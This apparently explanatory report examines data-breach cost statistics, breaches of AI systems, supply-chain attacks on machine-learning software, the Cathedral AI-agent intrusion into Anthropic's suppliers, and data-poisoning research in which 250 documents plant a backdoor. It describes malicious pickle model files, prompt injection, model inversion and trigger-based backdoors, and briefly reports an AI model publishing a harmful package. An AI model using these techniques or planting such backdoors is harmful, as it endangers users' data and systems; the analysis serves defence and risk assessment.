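The exact ratio between countries is also uncertain. IBM's 602 organisations come from 16 countries and regions, an average of about 38 each. Germany's mean fell from $5.31 million in 2024 to $4.03 million in 2025, then rose to $4.93 million in 2026. These swings of more than 20% are probably due partly to changes in which companies took part. The US figure has been the highest for years, so there is stronger evidence that a gap exists than for how large it is.

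### Time to detect and contain a breach

Organisations in IBM's 2026 survey took a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The total of 247 days was six more than the year before. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones.

SecureWorld attributes this gap of $1.33 million almost entirely to speed. Speed probably matters, since an intruder with more time can copy more data and reach more systems. But some breaches take longer because they are worse to begin with. If a hospital employee emails one spreadsheet to the wrong person, the hospital may contain the breach in a day. An intruder who has entered forty systems through a supplier will take longer to remove and cost more, however good the security team is.

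Changes over time also suggest that the speed of containment is only one influence on cost. Between IBM's 2021 and 2024 reports, the mean time to identify and contain a breach fell from 287 to 258 days, but the mean cost rose from $4.24 million to $4.88 million. Inflation accounts for some of that increase.

### Does AI in security save $1.93 million?

Security teams use AI and automation to spot suspicious activity, sort alerts and isolate infected computers without waiting for a person. In IBM's 2026 survey, breaches cost organisations that used these tools extensively a mean of $4.00 million, compared with $5.93 million for those that used none. The extensive users also dealt with breaches in 215 days, compared with 280 for non-users.

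IBM's press release states that companies using the tools "cut breach costs" by almost $2 million. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) presents the figure to executives as a reason to invest. IBM's 2025 report more accurately called a similar gap of $1.9 million a "correlation".

The organisations chose their own tools, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that the study does not control for how mature each security programme was. A company that can afford advanced AI tools may also have more staff, better backups and a rehearsed response plan, any of which could reduce the cost of a breach.

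The survey could also understate the saving from AI tools. Large companies may be more likely to buy them, and their breaches cost more, which would hide some of the benefit. The survey also includes only organisations that suffered a breach. If AI tools stop the easiest attacks, the remaining breaches will come from harder attacks and cost more than average, making the tools look less useful than they are. The survey therefore cannot establish whether the true saving is smaller or larger than $1.93 million.

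IBM's 2025 report compares each of 30 factors separately with the average breach, and 21 of them are associated with lower costs. Together, their apparent savings come to about $3.8 million, or 85% of the $4.44 million mean. An organisation is unlikely to save that much by adopting all 21. More probably, the same well-run organisations have many of these measures at once, so the apparent saving from each measure includes some of the effect of the others.

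Quantum security tools, which protect data against future quantum computers, were associated with a saving of $196,951, more than the $162,574 for generative AI security tools. They can't have saved this money by stopping quantum attacks, because no criminal was breaking encryption with a quantum computer in 2024. The tools might have helped indirectly, by making organisations review their encryption, but a simpler explanation is that only well-funded security teams had bought them.

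A randomised trial would give a much better answer. A security provider could choose at random which of its clients received an AI tool first, then compare the two groups after a year. Random assignment should give the groups similar budgets, staff and risks at the start. The researchers would need to count costs at every client, including those with no breach, in case the tool also prevented breaches.

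Such a trial would have to be large, because breach costs vary so much. If researchers compare the logarithms of the costs, the number of breaches they need in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × sigma² ÷ d²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 allow for a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Sigma is the spread of the logarithms, about 1.88 in Verizon's claims, and d is the effect to detect. For a fall from $5.93 million to $4.00 million, d is ln(5.93 ÷ 4.00), or about 0.39, so each group would need roughly 360 breaches. The Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical organisation has a 9.3% chance of an incident in a year. At that rate, a one-year trial would need nearly 4,000 organisations in each group.

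A cheaper trial could stage mock attacks and measure how quickly each group detected them, though it would not measure financial costs. Researchers could also use a natural experiment, such as an insurer beginning to require some of its customers to use a tool, and compare how costs changed for those customers and for similar ones without the requirement. This would remove the effect of stable differences between the groups, but not of anything else that changed for only one of them.

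### Have breaches become more expensive?

The median loss in Verizon's claims rose by about 80% between 2019 and 2024, from roughly $60,000 to $110,000, or about 46% after adjusting for the 23% rise in US consumer prices. The threshold for the top 10% of losses rose faster, from about $435,000 to $1.05 million, nearly doubling after inflation. The 2024 figures may change as insurers settle the remaining claims, and the mix of companies that buy cyber insurance may have changed too.

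By contrast, IBM's mean cost per breach rose from $3.92 million in the 2019 report to $4.88 million in 2024, a 24% increase, about the same as US inflation. The comparison is rough because IBM's sample is global, but it suggests that the average breach in the survey cost little more in real terms than five years earlier. The 2026 mean, a record $4.99 million, is only 2% above the 2024 figure before adjusting for inflation.

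Breach costs have risen in some industries and fallen in others. The Cyentia Institute found that the median loss, adjusted for inflation, rose from $58,500 in 2008 to $1.5 million in 2024 in professional services, but fell from $6.5 million to $142,300 in retail. The institute suspects that chip cards and stricter payment-security rules reduced the card data that thieves could steal from shops.

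Recent averages for large companies are too unstable to be conclusive. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Chubb's average claim from US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion doubled from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025, while claims from small companies stayed stable. But in NetDiligence's data, the average cost of an incident at a large company fell from $20.5 million in 2021 to $3.0 million in 2024. The 2021 figure includes a single loss of more than $500 million.

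## What do breaches of AI systems cost?

Breaches that target AI systems seem to cost about as much as other breaches, or somewhat more. The evidence is weak, because most of it comes from IBM's annual survey, which first included questions about AI in 2025 and has few cases of each type of attack. The survey also omits some losses specific to machine learning, such as the value of a stolen model.

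| IBM's findings | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a breach of AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
| Share of those without proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Incidents involving staff use of unapproved AI | 20% | 43% |
| Mean cost with unapproved AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Breaches in which attackers used AI | 16% | About 25% of malicious breaches |
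| Mean cost when attackers used AI | $4.49 million | $6.04 million |
| Mean cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |

### Attacks on AI models and applications

About 126 of the 602 organisations in the 2026 survey (21%) reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, compared with 78 of 600 (13%) the year before. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise this large, but the true change may be smaller, because another 8% of organisations in 2025 told IBM they were unsure whether their breach had involved an attack on AI. If all of them had suffered one, the 2025 share would also have been 21%.

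The most common causes in 2026 were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%), according to IBM. Both are weaknesses in the systems around a model, and similar ones expose ordinary databases. Compromised applications, APIs and plug-ins also came first in 2025, at 30%, followed by model inversion (24%) and evasion (21%), which uses specially designed inputs to make a model misbehave. Prompt injection, which slips instructions into the text a model processes, accounted for 17%, and data poisoning for 15%.

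Many of these attacks may not have exposed any data. In 2025, 31% of the affected organisations reported unauthorised access to sensitive data and 29% reported a loss of data integrity. IBM's summary states that 60% suffered "broad data compromise", which appears to be the sum of these two figures. Organisations could choose both answers, so the sum may count some of them twice.

Almost all the victims lacked proper access controls, which limit the people and programs that can use a model or its data. Only 40% of organisations in the 2026 survey reported using such controls. Taken at face value, the figures imply that 32% of organisations without access controls had an AI breach, compared with 4% of those with them. The real difference is probably smaller, because an organisation may judge its controls more harshly after a breach.

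In 2025, breaches of AI systems cost a mean of $4.46 million, almost exactly the average for all breaches. For 2026, Joos (2026), in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, gives means of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for the rest. These two groups cannot be the 21% of organisations that had an attack on AI and the other 79%, because the overall mean would then be $4.83 million instead of $4.99 million. About 46% of breaches would have to be in the more expensive group to produce a mean of $4.99 million. That group may include incidents involving unapproved AI tools, so the extra cost of an attack on an AI system in 2026 is unclear.

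### Staff use of unapproved AI

Employees often use AI tools that their employer has not approved, a practice known as shadow AI. The Johns Hopkins worker who put patient data into an outside tool is an example. The share of organisations reporting shadow AI incidents rose from 20% to 43% between the two reports. Part of the rise may come from better detection, since 11% of organisations in 2025 did not know whether they had suffered one.

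In the 2025 survey, only 44% of organisations with a shadow AI incident reported that the incident had compromised data. Many of the other incidents would not count as breaches under Verizon's definition.

In 2025, IBM published two estimates of how much shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach. Breaches involving shadow AI cost about $200,000 more than the overall average. Organisations where staff used a lot of shadow AI had breaches that cost $670,000 more than those with little or none. The larger figure compares types of organisation, so it may partly reflect other security problems at companies that cannot control which AI tools their staff use.

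Most organisations lack rules that would settle what counts as unapproved. In 2026, 68% had no AI governance policy in force, up from 63%. *Policy without control* breaks this down into 35% with no policy and 33% that were still writing one.

### Breaches in which the attacker used AI

IBM counts AI-enabled breaches separately, whatever their target. The 56% increase it reported is in their share of all breaches, which rose from 16% to about 25% (25 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.56), so the number of attacks may not have risen by 56%.

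The two shares may also be percentages of different totals. The 2025 report gives 16% as a share of all breaches, while *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (Palmer, 2026) describes the 2026 figure as a share of organisations that had suffered a malicious attack. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) refers instead to "more than one in four organisations globally".

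The costs help clarify what the 2026 figure means. Joos gives a mean of $6.04 million for breaches in which attackers used AI and $5.03 million for those without it. Both exceed the overall mean of $4.99 million, so the two groups cannot make up the whole sample. The costs are consistent with a comparison among malicious breaches only. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, puts these at 55% of all breaches.

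On that basis, about 83 organisations had an AI-enabled breach in 2026. If the 16% for 2025 referred to all breaches, the 2025 number was about 96, and AI-enabled breaches became slightly less common. If it referred only to malicious breaches, the number rose from about 49 to 83. The second reading seems more likely, since IBM presents the two shares as comparable.

Victims also have to judge whether an attacker used AI. Faked voices and videos made up 45% of AI-enabled attacks in 2026, and a victim can often recognise a fake afterwards by asking the person it imitated. Emails written by AI may look the same as those written by people, so the survey probably misses some of them. Some of the increase may also reflect greater awareness.

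The extra cost of about $1 million is new. In 2025, AI-enabled breaches cost only $50,000 more than the average breach. AI may have made attacks more damaging, but the choice of victims could also explain part of the gap. Financial services and energy had the highest concentration of AI-driven attacks, and breaches in financial services cost a mean of $6.3 million across all attack methods.

Some press coverage confuses this figure with the overall average. Security Management reports that the global average cost of a breach was $6 million, up from $4.99 million the previous year. The correct averages are $4.99 million for 2026 and $4.44 million for 2025.

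### Does model inversion cost $6 million?

Model inversion was the most expensive type of attack on AI in the 2026 survey, with a mean cost of $6.07 million, followed by prompt injection at $5.89 million. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes IBM as saying that such attacks extend the repair work "beyond technical recovery into trust and governance". This is plausible, since an organisation may have to work out what a model has revealed and to whom. But the mean is based on very few cases.

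In 2025, about 19 of the 78 organisations with an attack on AI (24%) reported model inversion. In 2026, the most common causes each affected 27% of about 126 organisations, so if IBM again listed inversion alongside those causes, it affected at most about 34.

IBM's sample is not random, but a calculation that treats it as random still shows roughly how much the average could move by chance:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √n

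The standard deviation measures how much costs vary, and n is the number of cases. IBM does not publish the standard deviation, but its country figures set a rough minimum. Mean costs in 2025 ranged from $1.22 million in Brazil to $10.22 million in the United States. Even if every breach within a country had cost the same, the standard deviation across the sample would have been about $2.5 million. With 30 cases, the margin would be $0.9 million either way.

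Costs also vary within countries. If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, which is common for breach costs, the margin of error is about $2.2 million, so the average for inversion could be anywhere from $3.9 million to $8.2 million.

The mix of countries could explain the whole difference in average cost between inversion breaches and all breaches. In 2026 the mean cost of a breach was $11.5 million for American organisations and, if they again made up 11% of the sample, about $4.2 million for others. Among 30 cases, replacing one non-American organisation with an American one would raise the average by about $0.24 million, so four or five replacements would account for the $1.08 million difference. IBM also singled out inversion because it had the highest average of several types, and the highest of several uncertain averages is more likely to be too high than too low.

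Inversion is also hard to detect. The attacker sends queries and studies the answers, so no files go missing and the attack may not trigger an alert. An organisation might find thousands of systematic queries in its logs, or see its training data published and rule out theft from the original database. Without such evidence, a respondent may be guessing whether inversion happened.

IBM defines inversion broadly, as inferring or reconstructing sensitive training data from a model's outputs, which includes training-data extraction. Some respondents may also have counted incidents in which a chatbot looked up confidential files in a connected database, even though nothing leaked from the model's weights. In 2025, organisations could report several causes for one incident, so the cost of a breach that combined inversion with a cloud misconfiguration may have counted towards both averages.

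### Costs that breach studies leave out

IBM has no separate cost category for retraining a poisoned model, though an organisation might report some of that work as part of its response to the breach.

Computing may be the cheapest part of repairing a small fine-tuned model. Suppose the hospital spends $5,000 on computing to retrain its discharge-letter model. If staff first check 10,000 notes for tampering, at five minutes each and $60 an hour, that costs another $50,000. Doctors must then test the new model, and staff have to write the letters by hand until the testing is finished. For a large base model trained from scratch, computing could easily be the largest cost.

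The cost figures also leave out a competitor's gain from a copied model. The victim still has the model and may record no loss until customers leave, perhaps after the interviews for a breach study have ended.

Regulators can also order a company to delete a model built on data it should not have held or used. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this in several settlements. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete facial recognition models developed with its users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of users who had closed their accounts. Everalbum paid no fine, so a study that counted only fines would record no regulatory cost.

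In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its facial recognition system, along with models and algorithms built from them.

All three cases concerned how the company itself had collected or used data, and none began with a theft by hackers. A breach could still lead to such an order if the investigation revealed that the company had no right to the data. The cost depends partly on whether the company recorded which data went into each version of a model. If it did, it may be able to return to an earlier version instead of starting again.

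### What is a stolen model worth?

The three main ways to value a stolen model can give very different estimates. Suppose a company spends $10 million developing a medical model and a competitor steals the weights.

The **cost to rebuild** is the amount needed to create an equivalent model today, including data, staff, computing and failed experiments. If cheaper hardware and newly published methods have reduced that cost to $6 million, a competitor that steals the model saves up to $6 million. This method is useful because invoices and payrolls supply much of the information. However, it measures what the thief gains, and the owner does not have to rebuild a model it still has.

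**Lost income.** This compares the profit the owner would have made without the theft with what it makes afterwards. Later losses count for less, because money received sooner can earn a return:

loss = sum over each year t of (profit without theft − profit with theft) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the annual discount rate. If the theft reduces profits by $3 million in the first year, $1 million in the second and $0.5 million in the third, the loss at a 10% rate is about $3.9 million. This method comes closest to measuring the harm to the owner, but it relies on a guess about what profits would have been without the theft, and customers may leave for other reasons.

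The **lost-lead method** estimates how much sooner the competitor catches up because of the breach. If the competitor would have needed 12 months to build a similar model and now needs two, the owner loses 10 months of its lead. If being ahead earns the owner an extra $300,000 a month in profit, the loss is $3 million. The method suits fast-moving fields, where a model may be obsolete in a year, but it requires knowing how close the competitor already was.

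Adding the three figures would count some losses twice, since the value of a lead is largely future income. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act prohibits similar double counting by letting a court add the thief's gain to the owner's actual loss only where the loss does not already include it.

None of the methods measures every kind of harm. A thief who uses the model for fraud, or extracts patient data from its weights, may harm people who have no stake in the owner's profits.

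### How insurers treat AI losses

Older insurance policies rarely mentioned AI, so it was unclear whether they covered losses involving it. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) reports that insurers are now adding AI exclusions to cyber, general liability, and errors and omissions policies, the last of which cover mistakes in professional services.

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest in three standard exclusions for commercial liability policies. They come from ISO, which drafts wording that many US insurers use. The law firm Fenwick describes a general liability exclusion for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). This exclusion matters more for harm caused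 by a model's output than for data breach costs, which companies usually insure through a cyber policy.

An AI exclusion in the cyber policy could affect even ordinary breaches. Suppose a criminal uses an AI-generated voice to obtain a password and steals the hospital's billing records. If the policy excludes any loss "arising out of" AI, the insurer might refuse to pay, even though the theft didn't involve the hospital's own models. A narrower exclusion for losses caused by the hospital's AI systems would leave the theft covered.

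It is uncertain how courts will interpret these exclusions. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* notes that insurers often word them broadly, but that the wording does not necessarily settle what a policy covers. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026) compares the situation with the early years of cyber insurance and the NotPetya malware attack of 2017. The drug company Merck claimed for its NotPetya losses under property policies, but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in Merck's favour in 2023.

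Insurers are also developing products that explicitly cover AI risks, so a company may be able to buy back some of the protection it loses. Exclusions could distort the statistics on breach costs. If policies stop covering AI losses, those losses will disappear from claims data such as Verizon's, and the typical insured loss could appear to fall while companies pay more themselves.

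## How do attackers get in through the software and services around a model?

An attacker can get into a machine-learning pipeline without knowing anything about machine learning. They might hide a program in a model file, tamper with a software package, find a database with no password, or break into a supplier. IBM's respondents named such weaknesses as the most common causes of AI breaches, and several incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how they work.

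### Model files that run code

Developers share models as files, and some file formats can hold programs as well as numbers. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which the popular machine-learning library PyTorch has long used for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a saved object. Most of these instructions create simple things such as numbers and lists, but some call a Python function, because Python can rebuild certain objects only by running code. An attacker can write a file that calls a function of their choice, such as one that runs system commands.

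As soon as someone loads the file, the code runs with that person's permissions. If a data scientist at the hospital tried out a base model from such a file, the attacker could read any patient notes that the data scientist could read. The model might still work normally afterwards and give no reason for suspicion.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Both contained code that would connect to an outside computer and let its owner control the victim's machine. Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous function calls, but its scanner missed the ones in these models because the files were malformed. The scanner stopped with an error, but Python runs the instructions in order and would have run the harmful ones before reaching the broken part. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of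 hearing from ReversingLabs and changed the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models were probably a test of the technique.

A safer approach is to use a format that contains no instructions. A safetensors file starts with a short header that lists the name, size and position of each block of weights, and the rest is raw numbers. The program that opens it copies the numbers into memory and does not need to call any function named in the file. A bug in that program could still be dangerous, but the security firm Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

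A model downloaded as a safetensors file can still be unsafe. Some models require the user to run Python code that comes with them. The model's numbers may also contain a backdoor, which no file format can prevent. Older models may exist only as pickle files, and converting one usually means opening it first, so the hospital should convert it on an isolated computer with no patient data or passwords.

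PyTorch partly protects users against malicious pickle files. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default blocked calls to functions outside an approved list when loading these files. Users of earlier versions could turn on a similar restriction, but PyTorch's developers later disclosed a flaw that let a malicious file bypass it.

### Compromised software packages

A machine-learning project may use hundreds of software packages that other people maintain. Python programmers usually download them from a public index called PyPI. Each package can require others, so a team may depend on software that its members didn't choose and may not know about. Anyone who can publish a new version of a widely used package can run code on the computers of everyone who installs that version.

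LiteLLM is an attractive target for such an attack. Developers use it to send requests to many companies' models through a single interface, so the computers that run it often hold API keys, the passwords that programs use to access those services. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), an attacker uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI on March 24, 2026. The attacker had bypassed the normal release process, so the official source code was clean.

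The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to OSV's advisory *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), the malware also installed a background service, disguised as a system tool, that contacted another address for further instructions. Deleting the package was therefore not enough, and the advisory told users to isolate the affected systems and replace every credential the malware could have reached.

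LiteLLM believes that the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner it ran as part of its release process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and OSV attributes the malicious uploads to an access token exposed through it. heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security company Endor Labs, which found that the same group had been using stolen credentials to move from project to project since late February.

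PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). This may be why some reports say the packages were available for several hours. At about 3.4 million downloads a day, LiteLLM would have had roughly 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 760,000 in the longer period. Even the lower figure probably overstates the number of victims, because many downloads are of older versions and automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

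The malware might have spread for much longer if it had been better written. Trend Micro (2026) reports that developers noticed it because a bug made it start endless copies of itself until their computers crashed.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and built a new release system with stronger controls. It also began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. LiteLLM (2026) reports that seven months later, on October 21, 2026, the new system "built, signed and published" another malicious version. This version reached PyPI and the Docker image registries, stole credentials, and loaded tools for controlling a computer remotely. LiteLLM withdrew it and announced the same day that it had contained the incident.

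Other AI packages have had similar problems. In May 2026 the security company Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the one the French AI company Mistral provides for using its models. Add-ons for AI agents can also be insecure. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* cites an audit of nearly 4,000 add-ons on one marketplace, in which more than a third had a security flaw and 13.4% had a critical one. Most of these flaws may be accidental, but attackers can still exploit them.

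Scanning packages before use catches some malware, but the scanner can itself be compromised. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes a case in which one of Anthropic's models placed a harmful package on PyPI, and 15 outside systems downloaded it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs packages to test them. The scanner ran the code, which sent out the company's credentials. A scanner that runs unknown software needs to be isolated from anything valuable, and the Trivy case shows that a scanner inside a release system needs the same isolation.

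### Databases and logs left open

Attackers can sometimes get in without running any code. In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz examined the public web addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Within minutes, Wiz found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password.

The database held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. It also accepted commands, so an intruder could have taken full control of it. Wiz looked at what the database contained but did not run more intrusive commands. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed off access to the database. Fortune (2025) reported the discovery at the end of the month.

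The earliest log entries dated from January 6, but DeepSeek may have exposed the database after that date, or exposed it earlier and deleted older entries. It is also unclear from Wiz's account whether anyone else had found the database. Wiz sells protection against this type of mistake, but DeepSeek's users would have been at risk regardless of why Wiz was looking.

Logs can also leak secrets inside an organisation. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed a bug that could copy API keys into its own logs when customers used certain custom safety filters. Administrators who could view spending records, and anyone with access to the customer's monitoring tools, might then see the keys. LiteLLM does not know how long the problem lasted. If a similar bug copied the password to the hospital's patient database into a log of model requests, an intruder who reached the log would have both the requests and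 the password.

The ordinary defences against open storage are requiring a password, blocking access from the public internet, and regularly checking from outside what strangers can reach. Logging less data and deleting it sooner limits the damage when one of these defences fails.

### Suppliers and contractors

Companies also give data to suppliers, whose security they can't directly control. OpenAI used Mixpanel to study how people interacted with its API website. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), criminals used a deceptive text message to break into Mixpanel's systems in November 2025 and copied a set of customer data.

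According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers. It did not include conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details. The main danger was that criminals could use it to write convincing fake messages to OpenAI's customers.

Mixpanel learned of the theft by November 9 but did not give OpenAI a copy of the affected data until November 25. OpenAI told the public the next day, stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, whom it had already notified. The breach did not reach OpenAI's own systems, but the company still had to investigate, and it depended on Mixpanel to find out whom to notify.

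Data-labelling firms hold more sensitive material, because they see what a company is trying to teach its models. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest such firms, had kept project instructions for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Other documents listed contractors' email addresses and pay details. Scale AI disabled public sharing and began an investigation.

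A supplier may also have access to the model itself. In April 2026 the trade site Salesforce Ben relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was offering to only a limited number of companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. Such use defeats the purpose of restricting access, though it does not reveal the model's weights.

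### The Cathedral case

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that it had gained access to Anthropic's internal business systems. Cathedral used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and worked under a scheme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for security flaws. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, and many other journalists led with the speed of the intrusion.

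Anthropic says that Cathedral spent several days trying to get in through Anthropic's own software and failed, then turned to products that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and administration. The agents got in through these in less than 12 hours. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours cover only the successful part of the work.

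The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to Cathedral's draft report. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These contained basic account records and some business contacts for customers and partners, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the source code of Anthropic's AI systems or the model weights.

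Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected products until their makers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, and it informed federal officials. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, according to a statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

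The two companies disagree about what the test means and how Cathedral conducted it. Cathedral's report describes a serious gap between what attackers can now do and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that the findings should be a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, not fully followed the scheme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral maintains that it accessed no more data than necessary.

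Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and government agencies, while Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Washington Post*'s invitation. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he also called the risk from connected third-party software a huge problem for everyone.

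Outsiders can't yet settle the dispute. The report is still a draft, and neither the suppliers nor the flaws have been named (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). It is also unclear how much further the agents could have gone. If Cathedral deliberately limited what it accessed, its failure to reach the weights is weak evidence that a hostile intruder would have failed too.

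In this case, the intruder used AI agents against an AI company, but the agents exploited ordinary business software and did not attack a model. They might have been able to enter a bank or a hospital through the same products. Whether the case counts as a data breach depends on whether Cathedral stayed within the access that Anthropic's scheme allowed.

### Signatures, inventories and credentials

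A digital signature lets users check that a model or package is the one its publisher released. The publisher's software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs it with a secret key. The user's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature against the publisher's public key. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for signing models. If the hospital signs its finished model and checks the signature each time it loads the file, it will notice when an intruder has replaced the weights.

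A signature cannot show that the publisher's systems were free of compromise. LiteLLM's malicious October release was signed because the attacker had compromised the system that signs releases. In November, LiteLLM switched from a stored key to keyless signing, in which the release system proves its identity and receives a temporary certificate for each signature. This leaves no long-term key to steal, but an attacker who controls the release system could still use it to sign something harmful.

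Users can also limit which versions they install. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected by the March attack because its developers had pinned its dependencies to exact versions instead of accepting the newest. Waiting a few days before installing a new release would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, since each was discovered within a day. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

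An inventory of components, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package in a system and its version. For machine learning, it should also cover base models, adapters and datasets. After the attack on Mistral's package, LiteLLM could tell its users they were safe because its software did not include that package. Without an inventory, the hospital might spend days searching its computers for the package. But an inventory does not block an attack, and it will miss any tool that staff install without telling anyone.

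Since most of these attackers were after credentials, the hospital can reduce the damage by making each credential less useful. The program that trains its discharge-letter model needs to read one folder of notes, but not to delete them, open the billing system or publish software. A thief can do much less with a key that only allows reading that folder and expires after an hour than with an administrator's permanent password.

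Short-lived keys still leave some risk. The March malware tried to obtain temporary access tokens directly from cloud providers' systems, and its background service could have let the attacker return for new ones. An hour may also be long enough to copy 10,000 patient notes. Short-lived keys work best with narrow permissions and monitoring that detects when a training program sends data to an unfamiliar address.

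## How can training data be poisoned, and how little does it take?

An attacker can interfere with a language model without breaking into any software, because these models learn largely from text that anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights, however much clean text the models learned from. It is less certain that an attacker could get those documents into a commercial training set, or that the backdoor would survive the rest of training.

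### What an attacker might want

One aim of poisoning is to plant a backdoor that a chosen trigger sets off. Researchers have planted backdoors that make models produce gibberish, answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, or run a command on the user's computer.

An attacker may instead want to slant a model's answers to all users. For example, a company could try to make models recommend its wound dressings over a rival's. This attack needs no trigger, and users may not notice it because the answers look normal.

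Other attackers simply want to make the model worse. Some opponents of AI have tried to do this by feeding faulty material to the programs that collect training data.

### Where poison can enter

The web is the most open route for poisoning, because pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a huge amount of text copied mostly from web pages.

Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, though an attacker could get work as one of the contractors who supply it.

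Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. A rater who consistently gives high ratings to harmful answers when a trigger is present can teach the model to produce them, as Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in a 2023 experiment.

Many deployed models look up documents before they answer, so a false document can change the answer without changing the model's weights. This is not strictly data poisoning, but the user may see the same result.

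### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

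Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to teach the model that gibberish follows the trigger. To test for this, the researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability of each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the text is as unpredictable as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

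The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

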